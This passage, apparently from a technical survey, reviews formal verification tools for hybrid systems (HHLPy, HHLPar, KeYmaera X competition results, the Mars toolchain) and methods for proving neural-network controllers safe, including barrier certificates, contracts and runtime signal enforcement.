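HHLPy is more automatic and runs in a web browser, but it accepts only sequential programs, without messages, interrupts or parallel processes. The user writes invariants into the program and names the rule that proves each one. In one example, x and t are clocks that start at 0, and the user adds the invariant x = t with the label `di`. The `di` rule checks that the Lie derivative of x − t is zero. HHLPy then reduces the triple to statements about real numbers and passes them to Z3 or Wolfram Engine. Many of its rules for differential equations come from André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL), the main alternative to the group's logic.

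*HHLPar* (Jin, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to parallel programs. The tool executes each process symbolically, with variables in place of numbers, and represents all its possible traces in one formula. For `ch?x`, the formula describes a process that waits for some time d, receives some value v and then sets x to v. The tool automatically combines the formulas of the different processes, a step that took a lot of manual work for the scheduler. For differential equations, it uses either a solution or an invariant.

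Jin and colleagues proved the tool's logic sound in Isabelle, but the tool is a Python program that relies on Wolfram Engine, so a programming error could still make it accept a false result. They tested it on only one simplified cruise control system, which doesn't show how well it handles many processes.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" in which teams run their own tools on shared problems. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare the group's provers with KeYmaera X, which is built on dL. These are the numbers of problems solved:

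| Tool | What the user supplies | Basic (of 61) | Nonlinear (of 141) | Simulink (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHL Prover | Interactive proof | 49 | – | – |
| HHLPy | Invariants and rules | 50 | 103 | 5 |
| KeYmaera X | Proof script | 60 | 101 | – |
| KeYmaera X | Some invariants or other hints | 49 | 56 | – |
| KeYmaera X | Nothing | 50 | 85 | – |

A dash means that the tool did not enter.

On the nonlinear problems, HHLPy and scripted KeYmaera X did about equally well. The two-problem difference means little because HHLPy had 300 seconds per problem and KeYmaera X had 60, on a different computer. More importantly, KeYmaera X solved 85 of these problems with no help. HHLPy failed on 38, mostly because the group could not find suitable invariants. The group's own methods for generating invariants would be an obvious remedy, but HHLPy still leaves this work to the user.

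KeYmaera X scored low with hints because its command-line interface no longer tries full automation when the user's hints fail. Its score with hints fell from 96 in 2025 to 56, while its fully automatic score rose from 59 to 85.

Some of the group's figures are old. Mitsch (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, already reports that HHL Prover solved 49 of what were then 60 problems. The 2026 figure comes from Isabelle 2020 with a library from December 2020, so it is almost certainly the same result. HHLPy's score of 50 on the basic problems also dates from 2022, but its nonlinear score has since risen from 90 to 103.

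HHLPy did not solve 11 of the basic problems. Eight could not be translated from dL into Hoare triples, one was not polynomial, and the group did not know how to prove the other two. The translation problem arises because a dL evolution may stop at any moment while its domain holds, so a safety property has to hold at every such moment, whereas an HCSP evolution stops only when its domain fails. The usual workaround is to add a clock that starts at an arbitrary value and counts down to zero, which makes the stopping time arbitrary again. dL can also express that *at least one* run reaches a goal, which a Hoare triple cannot do directly. For HHL Prover, the group also had to replace dL's tests with "if" statements, but Mitsch reports that such changes hardly affected the difficulty of the proofs.

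The five Simulink problems are small. In one of them, the translation merges a cruise controller and its vehicle into a single differential equation, so HHLPy can handle the system even though it does not support messages. HHLPy then needs to prove only seven statements.

A water tank from Simulink's documentation was harder. Its level changes by +10, −10 or −8 per time unit, depending on the valve, and has to stay between 190 and 1,100. No single invariant worked for all three rates, so the group treated them separately. While the tank fills, for instance, the invariant is x ≤ 1090 + 10t, where x is the level and t runs from 0 to 1 within each control step, so the level cannot pass 1,100 before the controller acts again. Given these invariants, HHLPy generated more than 690 statements, and its solvers proved all of them.

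### Communication in differential dynamic logic

Zhan and colleagues justify their logic partly by arguing that dL has no explicit, compositional way to handle communication and parallel processes, which its users have to encode in one sequential program. They acknowledge some attempts to change this and cite one from 2019.

dL itself lacks channels and parallel composition, but *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) adds both. Its calculus proves each process under assumptions about the messages it receives and commitments about those it sends, then combines the proofs. The new logic is a conservative extension of dL, so existing dL proofs remain valid. Compositional communication is therefore no longer an advantage of the group's work over the whole dL family. HCSP still differs in that a message can interrupt an evolution directly, and the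 ready sets force communication as soon as both sides are ready.

### From diagrams to C code

Few engineers write HCSP by hand, so Mars 2.0, a toolchain the group presented in 2024, starts from diagrams. Engineers describe the physics and control laws in Simulink, the switching between modes in Stateflow, and the architecture, such as threads and processors, in the language AADL. Mars translates these into one HCSP model, which the user can simulate or verify with HHL Prover or HHLPy. Mars then generates code in C or SystemC, a C++ library for modelling hardware and software.

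The group proves that the translation into HCSP and the code generation are correct. MathWorks, the maker of Stateflow, has not published a formal semantics for it, so the group had to prove its translation of the diagrams correct against its own definition of the semantics. The 112 Stateflow tests matter because only testing can check whether that definition matches the real product.

A computer cannot follow a continuous solution exactly, so the proof for C shows that the program's behaviour stays close to the model's, provided that the model is robust, meaning that small errors do not change which branch it takes. A thermostat whose temperature peaks at exactly its switching point is not robust, since a tiny rounding error could decide whether the heater goes off. Safety properties also need some margin, because if the model's water level can reach exactly 1,100, the level the program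 computes might slightly exceed it.

One of the larger examples, a cruise controller with six modes, is closer to industrial software than the simplified system used to test HHLPar. Proving that a model is safe still requires one of the provers, because generating code from it does not establish safety.

In HCSP, the connections between processes also never change. This is unrealistic for a phone in a moving car, which has to switch from one base station to the next. In 2025, Xu, Talpin and colleagues, including Zhan, introduced HpC, a hybrid version of Robin Milner's π-calculus, for systems whose connections change. In the π-calculus, processes can send each other channels as well as values, so a base station can send the phone the channel of the next station. HpC adds time and differential equations, and its main example is such a handover. The rules of Hybrid Hoare Logic do not apply directly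 to HpC, because the parallel rule can be used only when the channels two processes share are known in advance.

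## Neural-network controllers and other learned components (2019–2026)

The controllers in the previous sections are short programs. The lander's control law fits on one line, and the thermostat's controller has two conditions. A neural-network controller is a trained network N that maps the measured state x to a control input, so the physical system follows ẋ = f(x, N(x)). Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, often ReLU, which is max(0, z).

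The 2011 criterion and the SDP searches need polynomial equations, and with a neural network N as the controller the equations are no longer polynomial. A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, but analysing each on-off combination separately would mean up to 32 cases for 5 neurons and up to 2¹²⁸ for 128. Higher Lie derivatives may not exist where a neuron switches, because N has a kink there. The provers also rely on users to find invariants. Users can read the limits 18 and 22 off the thermostat's program, but the 4,545 parameters of a network with four inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output have no such meaning.

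Zhan's group does not appear to have published an HHL proof about a control loop with a neural network in it. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least 176 papers by Zhan up to November 2025, and none of their titles refers to such a proof. None of the 53 selected publications on his Peking University page mentions a neural network in its title.

Zhan co-authored a paper on a method with probabilistic guarantees, with his ISCAS colleague Xue Bai as first author, and another on a method that corrects a system's signals while it runs. Zhao Hengjun, who had developed the 2011 criterion with Liu and Zhan, later worked at Southwest University in Chongqing, where he trained neural networks as barrier certificates and controllers in papers that Zhan did not co-author. Other groups developed the methods that combine network checkers with hybrid-system provers.

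### Probabilistic guarantees from samples

In *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) relax the requirement that every initial state be safe. They look for a polynomial barrier certificate B and use interval arithmetic to enforce most of its conditions everywhere. They divide the state space into boxes and bound each term within a box; for example, if x is between 1 and 2, x² is between 1 and 4. This gives linear inequalities for the coefficients of B, which a computer can solve quickly even if the system's equations contain sines or square roots.

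The exception is the condition that B ≤ 0 on the initial states. The method checks this only at N random initial states and discards the k samples where it fails. If B were positive on a fraction ε of the initial states, the chance of drawing at most k such states would be the left side of

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Choosing ε so that this holds gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee: with confidence 1 − β, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the initial states is safe. Writing L for ln(1/β), it is enough that

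ε ≥ (k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / N.

Any initial state where B ≤ 0 is certainly safe for all time and under every disturbance in the model. The probability applies only to how much of the initial region B covers. A discarded state may also be safe, since another certificate might cover it.

One example is a pendulum whose gravity and friction coefficients can each vary between 0.9 and 1.1. When Xue and colleagues tried to cover all initial states with 10,000 boxes, the inequalities had no solution. With 10,000 random states instead, they found a certificate in 19 seconds and discarded 180 samples. For β = 10⁻¹², they report ε = 0.021, which is too low. With L = 27.6, the formula gives (180 + 27.6 + 103.5)/10,000, or 0.031. Leaving out the square-root term, 103.5, gives the reported value.

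Another problem is that the formula assumes B was fixed before the samples were drawn, but Xue and colleagues used the same samples to choose B. Their general theorem allows for this by counting the fitted coefficients, and gives an ε of about 0.04. A table in the paper lists 0.05, so it is more cautious to say that at least 95% of the initial states are safe.

The largest example has 101 variables, far more than any system that passed the exact checks described earlier. No samples had to be discarded. The paper gives ε as 0.003 in the text but 0.05 in the table. In a smaller example with two water tanks, the solver iSAT3 confirmed that the certificate holds for all initial states, which turned the probabilistic result into an ordinary proof.

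Without such a check, the guarantee does not specify where the uncovered states are. They may all be close together, perhaps at the highest speeds, and a real system may often start there, whereas the examples assume that all initial states are equally likely. Because ε is measured over starting states rather than time, it is not a failure rate per hour of operation. The method could in principle handle a neural controller, since interval arithmetic can also bound a network's output, but none of the examples has one.

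### Training a certificate and a controller

A neural network can also serve as the barrier certificate. In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues did this for systems with ordinary, known equations. Their certificate B must satisfy the strict condition that LB < 0 wherever B = 0. Because B must be differentiable, they replaced ReLU with a smoothed version, 0.5z + √(0.25z² + 0.0001).

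One of their examples was a two-variable system on which SDP-based searches had failed with polynomials of degree 6 and 8. A network with ten hidden neurons succeeded after about six minutes of training and 21 seconds of checking. SDP-based methods had trouble here partly because they need convex conditions, which training a network does not.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), Zhao and colleagues trained a second network as the controller, at the same time as the certificate. Their main example is a car that moves at speed 1 and should follow a straight line. If d is its distance from the line and θ its angle error, then

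ḋ = sin θ,  θ̇ = −N(d, θ).

The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ within π/16 of zero. It must keep d between −5 and 5 and θ within π/2 of zero. The controller has five hidden neurons and the certificate has ten. Together they have 62 parameters.

Training uses points on a grid, without simulating the car, and minimizes the total penalty

```
  sum over initial points             of  max(0,  B + ε₁)
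+ sum over unsafe points              of  max(0, −B + ε₂)
+ sum over points where |B| ≤ ε₄      of  max(0, LB + ε₃)
```

The last sum uses a narrow belt around the boundary because grid points almost never lie exactly on it. LB depends on the controller's output, so training adjusts both networks. The kinks in the controller cause no difficulty because the strict condition involves only the first Lie derivative of B, which contains N but not the derivative of N.

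A penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the grid points, so Zhao and colleagues use iSAT3 to check whether any state violates them. To make this check easier, they replace the smoothed ReLU and its derivative with straight pieces plus an error margin large enough to contain the exact curves. If iSAT3 finds no violation even with this margin, the original networks satisfy the conditions. If the check fails, the researchers increase the tolerances ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ and train further. The car's first controller failed with all three at zero and passed after they raised ε₃ to 0.01.

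| System | State variables | Training (s, average of five runs) | Check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Academic example | 3 | 891 | 6,071 |

These proofs cover closed loops with neural controllers and hold for unlimited time. But the controllers are tiny, and going from two state variables to three increased the checking time from seconds to up to 100 minutes. The method also trains its own controller, so the results do not show that it could verify a large network trained by someone else for another purpose.

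The first verified controller kept the car within the safety limits but well away from the line. Zhao and colleagues added penalties that encourage the car to settle on the line, and in simulation the new controller performed about as well as a standard linear one. The examples show that one can prove a neural controller safe, but they give little reason to prefer one for these systems.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation the check requires. In *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues give the certificate network a special structure and return counterexamples to training. (The first author is Zhao Hanrui, not Zhao Hengjun, but Zeng Xia worked on both projects.) Researchers have also developed exact checks for certificates that use ordinary ReLU. Such a certificate is linear within each region where no neuron switches, so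 a checker can examine each region that the boundary B = 0 crosses. The check also needs a condition where two regions meet, because the certificate has no derivative there.

### Separating the network from the physics

Another approach analyses the network and the differential equations separately, using a contract, which specifies which control inputs are acceptable in which states. One proof shows that the control loop is safe with *any* controller that meets the contract, and a separate check shows that the network meets it.

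Suppose a network sets the power u of the thermostat's heater once a minute, so that ẋ = 0.1(10 + 20u − x). A possible contract is

- 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 always,
- u ≤ 0.6 if x ≥ 22,
- u ≥ 0.4 if x ≤ 18.

With u at most 0.6, a room at 22 degrees or more cannot get warmer, because ẋ is at most 0.1(22 − x). Similarly, a room at 18 degrees or less cannot get colder. A room between these limits can drift past them for at most a minute before the next reading. So a room that starts between 18 and 22 degrees stays between about 17.2 and 22.8, as with the original controller.

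This argument applies to any network that meets the contract, so we only need to check that N(x) meets it for every x between 17.2 and 22.8. This check involves no differential equations. For example, the one-neuron network N(x) = 0.2 · max(0, 22 − x) passes because its output is between 0.8 and 0.96 from 17.2 to 18 degrees, falls to zero at 22, and stays at zero above that. If the network is retrained, only this check has to be repeated. It can still take a lot of computation for large networks, since checking properties of neural networks is NP-hard in general.

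Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced a method of this kind, VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). VerSAILLE derives the contract from a safety proof in dL. Such contracts often contain products of variables, like v² in the train's braking condition, but most network checkers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that breaks the nonlinear question into linear ones. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that does not depend on a particular prover.

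Hybrid Hoare Logic seems well suited to the first of the two proofs. Its rule for receiving a message already covers every value that might arrive, so a user could verify the room by assuming that messages on the channel `heat` satisfy the contract. A connection to a network checker is still missing.

### Correcting signals at run time

If a network is too large to check, a monitor can correct its output while the system runs. Su, Shankar and colleagues developed such a method with Zhan in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), partly because the behaviour of some AI modules makes formal verification difficult or impossible.

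The requirements are formulas of signal temporal logic (STL), a language for timed requirements on real-valued signals. For a car approaching a red light, one requirement is

(v ≤ 30) U₍₅,₁₀₎ (v = 0).

Here U means "until", and the subscript gives a time interval that includes both ends. The speed v must reach zero at some time between 5 and 10 seconds, and must not exceed 30 before then.

The enforcer first converts the signal into a series of events, recording one whenever a condition becomes true or false, and at times 0, 5 and 10, when the requirement can change. A timed transducer, which is a finite automaton with clocks and outputs, reads these events. For each event, it either leaves the signal unchanged or outputs the condition to restore, and an optimizer then finds the nearest value that satisfies that condition. For example, the enforcer changes v to 30 if it is 34 after three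 seconds, and to zero if it is still 20 after ten seconds.

Su and colleagues state that the corrected signal always satisfies the formula, that signals that already satisfy it stay unchanged, and that corrections are as small as possible. The last claim holds for each correction separately but not for the signal as a whole, which is how they define it. Suppose the speed falls to 2 after six seconds and then rises to 20. The smallest correction would be to change 2 to zero. But the enforcer has no access to future speeds, so it waits until the deadline and has to change 20 to zero.

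The method needs no model of the controller, which can be a network of any size. It also uses no model of the car, which is a serious limitation. A real car cannot go from 20 to zero in an instant, so correcting its measured speed would change a number without stopping the car. The guarantee is useful only for signals that the system can set. Another test case comes closer to meeting this condition. It requires a battery's charging current to stay below 10 between 2 and 10 seconds unless the voltage has reached 4.2 volts, and a charger can limit its current.

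In tests with up to 20 violations per signal, the Python prototype always took less than 0.35 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. However, the formulas cannot be nested, which rules out common requirements such as "whenever an obstacle appears, the car brakes within two seconds", where one timed condition lies inside another.

Enforcement would work well with the contracts described above. A monitor that limits the heater to 0.6 whenever the room is at 22 degrees or more, and enforces the other two conditions in the same way, makes any network meet the thermostat's contract. The proof about the room then applies without checking the network. That proof still requires a model of the room, and only it can show that the contract is strong enough.

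### Learned models, specifications and running times

Most of Zhan's other recent work on learning uses it to help with verification. *Inferring Switched Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2021) and *Derivative-Agnostic Inference of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* (2025) construct a model from recorded behaviour when a system's equations are unknown. The second method avoids derivative estimates, which are very sensitive to noise. If temperature readings are 0.01 seconds apart and each can be wrong by 0.01 degrees, the estimated rate of change can be wrong by 2 degrees per second. With either method, the recordings may not include the situation in which the real system fails, and a proof about the inferred model would then miss it.

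Language models can help with writing the requirements. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) is about translating ordinary sentences into STL, and csauthors.net lists a second paper on the same task, which uses reinforcement learning and dates from November 2025. "The car must stop within ten seconds" may mean that its speed reaches zero at least once, or that it stays at zero afterwards. If the translation picks the wrong meaning, later proofs will be about the wrong property and won't reveal the error, so someone still has to read the formula.

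Two other papers from 2025 concern learned components themselves. *Learning Subject to Constraints via Abstract Gradient Descent* aims to build requirements into a component during training. *WCET Estimation for CNN Inference on FPGA SoC With Multi-DPU Engines* estimates the worst-case execution time of convolutional neural networks on embedded chips. It does not address whether the network's answer is right, but timing matters for safety as well. For example, the proof for the lander assumes a new thrust value every 0.128 seconds and would not apply if a network sometimes took longer.
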